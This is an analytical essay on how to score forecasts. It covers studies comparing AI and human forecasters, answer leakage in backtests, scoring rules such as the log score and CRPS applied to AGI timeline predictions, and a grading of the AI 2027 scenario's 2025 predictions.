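Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a single winner always gives forecasters a strict reason to be honest. They propose a lottery in which forecasters who score better relative to the other contestants have a better chance of winning. When there are many events, they run a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, as long as learning about one event wouldn't change the forecasters' beliefs about another. Few contest organisers are likely to choose winners by lottery, though. Sharing the prize money according to score, as Metaculus did in 2022, is easier to explain and at least reduces the reward for finishing just ahead of someone else.

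### Did the experts beat o3?

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* compared forecasts by twelve AI models with those of ten people Metaculus had hired for their good records. It concludes that the experts were far better, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. But the experts' figure is a median over questions, while o3's appears to be a mean.

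The paper confusingly lists o3's score under "median ensemble". This refers to the median of the five answers the model gave to each question. The paper defines the Brier score as an average over questions. Using the mean of the five answers instead of the median gives almost the same score, 0.1362. The paper also reports the experts' mean.

| Questions | Experts' median | Experts' mean | Best model's mean |
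|---|---|---|---|
| Main set: 334, of which experts answered 157 | 0.0225 | 0.1573 | 0.1352 (o3) |
| Hold-out set: 130, of which experts answered 41 | 0.0196 | 0.1222 | 0.1307 (o3-pro) |

o3 has a better mean score than the experts on the main set, and the experts have a better mean score than the best model on the hold-out set. Neither gap is convincing. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap is about as large as its standard error on the main set and about a quarter of its standard error on the hold-out set. The experts also answered fewer than half of the questions, so comparing both sides on only those questions would be much more informative.

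The median is a poor way to compare forecasters because it ignores how badly they do on their worst questions. In the earlier example with ten events, the forecaster at 0.99 has a median Brier score of 0.0001, which the miss doesn't affect. The median also isn't proper, since anyone who expects to be right more than half the time can improve it by exaggerating. The experts' median of 0.0225 means they were typically within about 15 percentage points of the outcome, since $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. But their mean is seven times as high, so some of their forecasts must have been badly wrong.

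The paper also says that o3 beat the human crowd, comparing o3's score with a crowd score of 0.149 from an earlier study. That crowd answered different questions, and the paper notes that such scores are only broadly comparable, so this is weak evidence too.

### Leaked answers

Testing AI systems on past events is much quicker than waiting for new ones, but a system may have access to the answers. The answers may be in its training data, or its search tool may return an article that has the wrong date or was updated after the event.

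The same paper checked for leaks in its news articles. For the main set, it collected articles after the events and filtered them by date. For the hold-out set, it collected them on the day each question opened. If leaks had helped the models much, their scores should have been worse on the hold-out set. Using the median of five answers, o3's score worsened from 0.1352 to 0.1375 and GPT-4.1's from 0.1542 to 0.1575, while GPT-4o's improved from 0.1883 to 0.1765. This is reassuring, but the two sets contained different questions and the standard error of o3's change is about 0.018, so the check could easily have missed a leak that improved o3's score by 0.02.

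Even a small amount of leaked information can decide a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes an AI system that scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If each question used 30 results and the leaks were spread at random, about 39% of questions would have at least one. The leaks may well have been concentrated in fewer questions, and not every leak reveals the answer. But the whole 0.003 gap would disappear if leaks had improved the system's score from 0.15 to a perfect 0 on just 2% of questions. The developers also tested the system on 64 markets that hadn't resolved, but say this was too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

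A model can also have an advantage when its training data contains none of the outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested Claude Opus 5 on past questions and saw no sign of foreknowledge in a sample of the model's searches. But the model's training data ran closer to the dates of the questions than that of some other models. The data therefore included more recent news, and the model could search more effectively. A fair ranking of models should show when each one's training data ended.

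### AI and human forecasters in late 2026

Forecasts of future events avoid the leakage problem, and the best AI systems have been catching up quickly on them. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, though the two had no questions in common. Compared with always saying 50%, the superforecasters got 68% of the way to a perfect score and GPT-4.5 got 60%. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026.

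In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Tests of the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because noisy data can also hide a real difference. The institute is careful about this, and says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

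Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The superforecasters had beaten the market price, so copying that price wouldn't have been enough to outrank them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the comparison is extrapolated, because the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in 2024. Its survey, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, adds that many questions favour AI because of its access to data, and that with so many systems tested, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. The last objection has some merit. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky result, the chance of at least one lucky result would be 88%. But AI systems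 often make similar mistakes, which lowers that figure, and several systems from different companies are now close to the top. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about extrapolation is correct, and the institute also lists it as a caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving AI bots and its professional forecasters, the Pros, the same questions. The scores below compare a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better.

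| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season. This implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the Pros or the bots could still have a meaningful lead. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a narrower margin of about 3.6 points. The spring p-value of 0.247 isn't directly comparable with the summer one because it comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.49.

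The result also depends on which forecasters are compared. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten bots. In the individual rankings, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that ended on September 5, AI systems finished first, second and fifth. It was the first time an AI had won. Rankings like this can change quickly. Two weeks earlier, AI systems were first, fourth and fifth, according to a leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). If the Cup still adds up scores over questions, as Metaculus tournaments did in 2022, it favours bots, because a bot can answer every question and update every day, while a more accurate human who skips half the questions gets no points for those.

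Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems are about level with top human forecasters on short-range questions with clear criteria. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now thinks it is close.

AI forecasters may still trail top humans on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions and were working on a new test to measure the gap.

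## Scoring AI timeline predictions

Forecasting tournaments work because their questions are answered soon. AI timeline predictions mostly go unscored because the predicted AI doesn't exist yet, but some researchers disagree that it doesn't. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Other definitions require much more, so two people who expect the same future can give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

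Many forecasters give only a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. Others attach conditions, such as no serious disruption to science, and a scorer has to void these forecasts if the condition fails. But each year without AGI still provides some measurable evidence about who was right.

### Reducing statements to single dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared predictions without waiting for an outcome. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one year, which he called the "median" estimate. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI by a certain year, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's estimate. If someone predicted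 only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it, because the list had few of either, in about equal numbers.

Ordinary phrases were harder to code. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, could mean a range with its midpoint in 2015 or a forecast of 2030. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and judged each case.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts contradicted each other, often by fifty years, and did no better than anyone else. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

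The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise, but did have one for predictions based on "expert authority", which marked exactly 62 of them. That column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts, so an AI researcher who argued from hardware trends counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups.

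Sotala (2016) accepted the criticism in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and blamed a misunderstanding about what the coded data meant. By then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in their 2014 paper. Sotala pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields. Of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but still thought every group except the last favoured that range. This breakdown partly supports the claim that forecasters tend to predict AI in a couple of decades, but not the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

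AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, also edited the dataset and coded it differently. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. For each prediction, it recorded the earliest date at which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the latest date at which it implied the opposite, or both. For "AI will not be here by 2080", it recorded only the latest date at which AI was implied to be unlikely.

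| | Armstrong's dates, 95 predictions | Armstrong's dates, edited list | AI "more likely than not" | AI "less likely than not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

The median moves by at most seven years, but the mean by 27, because a few extreme predictions dominate it. Both methods can mislead. Armstrong's rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. Under the AI Impacts rule, "AI will obviously exist before 3000" would count as a prediction of 3000.

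Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 failed predictions with the full set, found a similar pattern, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2011, without AI, six of the nine predictions have failed, including all three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions had an average timeline of about 17 years, compared with 20 for the full set, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. Any tally of timeline predictions whose dates have passed over-represents short ones in this way.

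### How the question moves the median

Surveys avoid much of this coding because everyone answers a set question. According to AI Impacts, their median predictions are roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, possibly because surveys also reach people who wouldn't have volunteered a prediction.

The organisation has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round, published in September 2026, put the median forecast at 2042. Earlier medians were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, so the latest figure is already dated. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers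 at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues it samples.

AI Impacts asks other respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable, and their median answer was 2098. The 56-year gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, with medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations. They couldn't explain it, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Some may also have thought about when employers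 would adopt the machines, though both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Sarma and colleagues make that last misreading in their 2026 review of AGI forecasts. They say the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts its wording. If professional readers of the survey can misread it this way, some respondents probably did too.

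The answer format also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it arrives within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the median forecast was 17 years away among respondents who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The headline date was 2047, but it would have been about 2040 with only the first format and about 2057 with only the second.

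To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. The choice of averaging method can matter more. Suppose two people each expect a constant yearly chance of HLMI, with medians of 10 and 100 years. The average of their medians is 55 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years.

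Changing the question between surveys can create an apparent trend. *2022 AI expert survey results* warns that the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* reworded the definition of HLMI, so much of its data can't be compared directly with the other rounds. A member of the 2019 team replied that people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the same question both times. Comparing only those people's answers from 2016 and 2019 avoids the problem.

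Other current medians come from Metaculus and from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
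| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a Turing test, a pronoun test and a school maths exam, and learns a hard Atari game | August 2028 |
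| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, which passes a harder Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on broad knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 |

The same experts gave dates twenty years apart for two definitions, so readers learn very little from a headline that gives only "2030" or "2050". Superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both definitions, 2047 for the occupations and 2028 for the eight-hour tasks.

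The panel's 2050 also has a condition attached. The experts' median chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%, and 2050 is the median if it does. That puts the overall chance by 2050 at roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median must be later. (The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions.)

### What a median leaves open

Scoring a timeline prediction requires a probability for each year, plus one for "later or never". Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year and the scorer spreads the probability evenly between the stated dates, each year from 2028 to 2034 gets about 3.6% and each year from 2035 to 2045 about 2.3%. The remaining 25% covers everything after 2045.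 Spreading the probability differently would change the yearly figures but not the total for each period.

With only a median, the scorer chooses nearly everything. The forecasters below all have a median of ten years.

| How the forecaster spreads the probability | Chance by year 5 | Chance by year 20 | Log score if nothing by year 5 | Log score if nothing by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year, given no arrival so far | 29% | 75% | −0.347 | −1.386 |
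| A bell curve centred on year 10, with a standard deviation of two years | 0.6% | Over 99.9% | −0.006 | −15.1 |
| 50% spread evenly over ten years, 50% never | 25% | 50% | −0.288 | −0.693 |

Each log score here is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet". Before the forecaster's median date, the score lies between −0.693 and 0, because the forecaster gave "not yet" at least a 50% chance. The score has no lower limit after that date.

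A scorer who has only a median can calculate the score under several distribution shapes and publish the range. Asking the forecaster for a few more points, such as the dates for 10% and 90% probability, is much better. For a phrase like "AI will probably exist by 2040", the scorer also has to turn "probably" into a number before choosing a shape.

### Scoring "not yet"

A date forecast is censored until the event happens, because we know only that the date is later than today. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They keep those patients in the analysis because knowing that someone survived for five years, for example, is informative. Scorers can keep open forecasts for the same reason.

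Suppose forecaster A gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the end of year 1, and forecaster B gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, A gave the actual outcome a 70% chance and B gave it 95%. Their log scores are ln 0.70 = −0.357 and ln 0.95 = −0.051. B leads by 0.305, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. A reader who had thought A and B equally likely to be right should now favour B by 58% to 42%. The evidence for B is weak because A also thought AGI would probably not arrive in the first year.

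Now suppose it arrives in year 3, to which A gave 20% and B gave 3%. Their final scores are ln 0.20 = −1.609 and ln 0.03 = −3.507, and the likelihood ratio is 6.7 in A's favour.

The final score already includes the interim one. If $p_3$ is the probability given to year 3, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the probabilities of no arrival by the end of years 1 and 2, then

$$\ln p_3 = \ln S_1 + \ln\frac{S_2}{S_1} + \ln\frac{p_3}{S_2}.$$

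The first term is the score after one year. The second is for the forecast that year 2 would also pass without AGI, given that year 1 had, and the third is for arrival in year 3, given no arrival before. If A had given year 2 a 25% chance and B had given it 4%, the scores build up like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival in year 1 | −0.357 | −0.051 |
| No arrival in year 2 | −0.442 | −0.043 |
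| Arrival in year 3 | −0.811 | −3.412 |
| Final score | −1.609 | −3.507 |

The columns differ from the totals by 0.001 because of rounding. When AGI arrives, the scorer should replace the interim score with the final one, because adding the two would count the early years twice.

Each year without AGI worsens both forecasters' scores, but it worsens A's more as long as A gives a higher chance than B of AGI arriving in the coming year. If a ranking of AI timelines is published before AGI exists, the forecasters who predict the latest arrival will therefore tend to be at the top, including those who are badly wrong.

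The interim score is still fair. If A's 30% is correct, there is a 30% chance that A gains ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 on B in the first year and a 70% chance that A loses 0.305. On average, A comes out 0.32 ahead. But A's gains are concentrated in a single year that may not have come yet, so a small lead for B, the late forecaster, is to be expected whether or not A is right.

Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if both mean the same thing by AGI. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, while Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by the same year. If neither exists at the end of 2027, the survey's log score will be −0.105 and Astral Codex Ten's will be −0.288. But HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, while Astral Codex Ten's AGI only has to do most office work, so the survey's better score would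 partly reflect its stricter definition.

When forecasters change their minds, the scorer can keep scoring the original forecast, or use each year's newest forecast for the year ahead and add up the terms as in the table. The first method measures how far ahead someone could see, while the second measures how well they kept up with developments and prevents a prediction they abandoned long ago from dominating their record.

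### Counting how many years a forecast missed by

The log score depends only on the probability given to the year the event happened. Suppose AGI arrives in year 10. Forecaster C gave year 9 a 90% chance and year 10 a 10% chance. Forecaster D also gave year 10 a 10% chance, but put the other 90% on year 30. Both score ln 0.10 = −2.303, although C put 90% on a year that was off by one and D put 90% on a year that was off by twenty.

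The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) distinguishes between them. It treats every date as a separate yes/no question, "Will AGI exist by then?", and adds up the Brier scores over all dates:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \left(F(t) - o(t)\right)^2 dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the forecast probability of arrival by date $t$, and $o(t)$ is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. Lower is better. With time measured in years, a forecast of a single date scores exactly the number of years it missed by. In yearly steps, C scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for having wrongly expected AGI by the end of year 9. D makes an error of the same size at the end of each of twenty years and scores 16.2.

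The CRPS also gives partial scores before AGI arrives. If year 1 ends without AGI, A has accumulated $0.30^2 = 0.09$ and B has accumulated $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. These amounts stay in the final score because later events cannot change whether AGI existed in year 1.

CRPS also punishes a forecast less harshly than the log score when the scorer has guessed the forecast's shape. After twenty years without AGI, the bell curve in the earlier table has a log score of −15.1, and the constant yearly chance has −1.4. Their CRPS totals so far, in yearly steps, are about 9.4 and 5.4. The bell curve still does worse, but not absurdly so. This matters if the forecaster said only "around ten years" and the scorer supplied the two-year standard deviation.

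The CRPS needs an end date, because a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AGI will never exist has 0.01 added to their score for every year after it arrives, without limit. Stopping after 20 years rather than 100 can change who wins. The log score doesn't have this problem, and its likelihood ratios show directly how much one forecaster has gained on another. The log score is better when forecasters have supplied full probabilities. The CRPS is better when the scorer had to fill in most of the probabilities or wants to give credit for near misses in time.

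### "By 2030" and "not before 2030"

Many people don't give probabilities and say only that something will exist by 2030 or that it won't exist before then. If it appears before 2030, the scorer can immediately mark the first forecast right and the second wrong. Otherwise, the scorer has to wait until 2030 to mark the first wrong and the second right.

Suppose an optimist predicts that each of ten technologies will exist before 2030, and a sceptic predicts that none of them will. By the end of 2026, three exist. If a scorer counts only the claims settled by then, the optimist has 3 right out of 3 and the sceptic has 0. If no more arrive before 2030, the optimist will finish with 3 right out of 10 and the sceptic with 7.

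An interim tally of settled claims favours optimists, while the interim log score usually favours sceptics. The log score is still proper and includes every open forecast. The simplest way to correct the tally's bias is to leave out every claim whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its outcome is already clear.

Rodney Brooks's scorecard is a good test case because he uses both "no earlier than" and "by" predictions. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says his predictions have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

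In mid-2026 Brooks graded seven more of his 2018 predictions early. He says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this leaves 19 open, none dated before 2030. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, which he graded as correct. He had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and he is almost certainly right, since their share was below 8.5% in 2025. He had also predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks doesn't believe it can then grow fivefold in a year.

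The seventh prediction was that suborbital tourist flights would be leaving more than once a week by 2026. In January, one of the two companies in the business paused its flights for two years, and the other is still building new vehicles. Brooks introduces this as one of two space predictions that proved correct, but then says he was too optimistic. It should count as a miss.

Grading NET predictions early reduces the bias against them, but it scores them on the forecaster's opinion of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. If each of the six early grades independently has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Early grades belong in a separate column until the predictions' dates arrive.

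Brooks also changed what counts as driverless. In 2018 he meant cars with no human help, but for the 50-city prediction he now accepts services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can intervene. This was generous, since it made the prediction easier to refute. But he also predicted in the same table that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to have refuted this years before 2032 under the relaxed definition, though the prediction may still be right under the original one. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things, such as Waymo, that seem to have happened but weren't delivered as promised. A scorer should apply one definition to the whole table or report the results under both.

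A NET prediction also counts as correct even if its date is far too early. Brooks now thinks his prediction of people on Mars no earlier than 2032 was "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark it as "not wrong" when the date comes. It would be equally right if nobody ever went. A forecaster can make a NET prediction safer by choosing an earlier year and a BY prediction safer by choosing a later one, so either form alone gives little information about when the forecaster expects the event.

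A prediction can combine a "no earlier than" date with a "by" date to give a window. Brooks, for example, predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts the rise of large language models in 2023 as a success and admits that he was lucky with the date. But these models are deep-learning systems, so a strict grader could decide that they don't count, regardless of the timing.

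"Not this year" is an even safer prediction, because the forecaster can renew it. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and describes this as a holdover from the previous year. Someone who says "not this year" annually for twenty years and is wrong only in the last has a hit rate of 95%, much like someone who never forecasts a tornado. The single miss counts for more under the log score. If the forecaster had given "not this year" a 99% probability each time, the total penalty would be 0.19 for the nineteen correct years and 4.61 for the last one.

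### Scores that don't wait for an outcome

Waiting decades for a result makes it hard to reward forecasters for careful work now. Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid this wait. The organiser divides the forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast, so the scores are available as soon as everyone has answered.

The reasoning is that if all you know about the other group is that its members are well informed and trying hard, your best guess at their median is your own best estimate of the truth. Working harder on the question should then improve your score, even though nobody checks your answer against what actually happens.

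Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for repeating their peers' mistakes, even when they know the peers are wrong. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median for HLMI was 2059. Someone who had concluded that it would be 2047 could have expected a worse score for saying so, though 2047 was the survey's median a year later. Two groups who read the same papers will also tend to share the same errors, and their agreement will look like accuracy. The method is probably most useful when the main problem is that forecasters don't put in enough effort, and least useful when a few people have unusual but sound reasons for disagreeing with everyone else.

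A related approach waits for an outcome but has a panel judge what it was. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of them would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal. The two statements are very different, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario also believes there is no chance that a majority will.

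The panel's AGI question likewise asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question an answer even if nobody can write a precise test for AGI, but forecasters must also predict future experts' standards as well as future technology. If those experts split as the researchers in the Cybernews poll did, the panel could take years after a system is built to reach a majority on whether it is AGI.

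## Grading AI forecasts that have already come due

Some AI forecasts are about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues and can be graded long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. Forecasters also use the grades as evidence about AGI timelines. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI at a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened.

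The group mainly wanted to know how fast AI was progressing relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, so it measured a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The group put the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions to be on track.

### Turning a missed target into a speed

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a simple example. *AI 2027* had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives

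$$\text{pace} = \frac{74.5-72}{85-72} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19.$$

The gain is so small that minor differences in the data affect the estimated pace. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) put the top leaderboard score at about 75.2% on July 1, which would raise the pace to 25%.

Another method compares how long the scenario and the real world took to reach the same level. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so real progress ran at 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's pace. The two methods agree when a quantity grows in a straight line, but can differ a lot when growth speeds up or slows down.

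The group uses the overall pace to adjust its dates. The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the range the group reports. The group then allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

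### What the 65% depends on

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. Computing power therefore counted only once. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a higher figure and an earlier projected takeoff.

| Average | Pace | Start of takeoff, before allowing for slower growth |
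|---|---|---|
| Lowest average over categories | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by almost a year. The group has a good reason for its choice, since most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and benchmarks and revenue track that more directly. The choice also makes the group's own forecast look worse, so it isn't self-serving. If all seven predictions about computing power had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

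Averaging paces also gives a different result from averaging arrival times. Suppose one quantity moves at 50% of the predicted pace and another at 150%. The average pace is 100%, but a milestone due after 20 months would arrive after 40 months at the first pace and about 13 at the second. These average about 27 months, which implies a pace of 75%. And if automating AI research requires several abilities, the slowest to develop may matter more than any average.

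The group reports two grades for one of its predictions because it published the prediction with an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. This "time horizon" grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. The graph published at the time mistakenly showed faster growth, and the actual pace was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The first figure is better for judging the model, and the second for judging what readers were told.

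The hardest number to grade is "uplift", the group's term for how much AI speeds up AI research, because no leaderboard reports it. A METR trial with early-2025 tools found that open-source developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median speed-up of 2x in their coding. The group lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025 in response to evidence like this, so its estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

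The choice of starting point can change the score a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the scenario starts with an uplift of 1.3x and predicts 1.6x by the end of the year, but the forecasters later decide that the true figures were 1.1x and 1.3x. There was no progress from the original starting point, but uplift rose by 0.2 from the revised one, which is 67% of the forecast rise of 0.3. The group used the original starting point, which is the harsher choice.

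A reader commented that forecasts of takeoff seem to depend heavily on uplift, so the poor data matter a lot, and suspected that the group was underestimating it. In a later update, the group said that the low grade does reflect a real way the world is behind schedule, but that "pace" describes uplift less naturally than it describes the other measures. I think both are right, and a careful summary would report uplift separately rather than average it with revenue.

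### Grading the descriptions in words

AI Futures Project also comments on nine passages that describe 2025 without numbers. It accepts three without reservation: the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, the prediction that companies would update their models frequently, and the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules. The group admits that this description was already true when the scenario came out.

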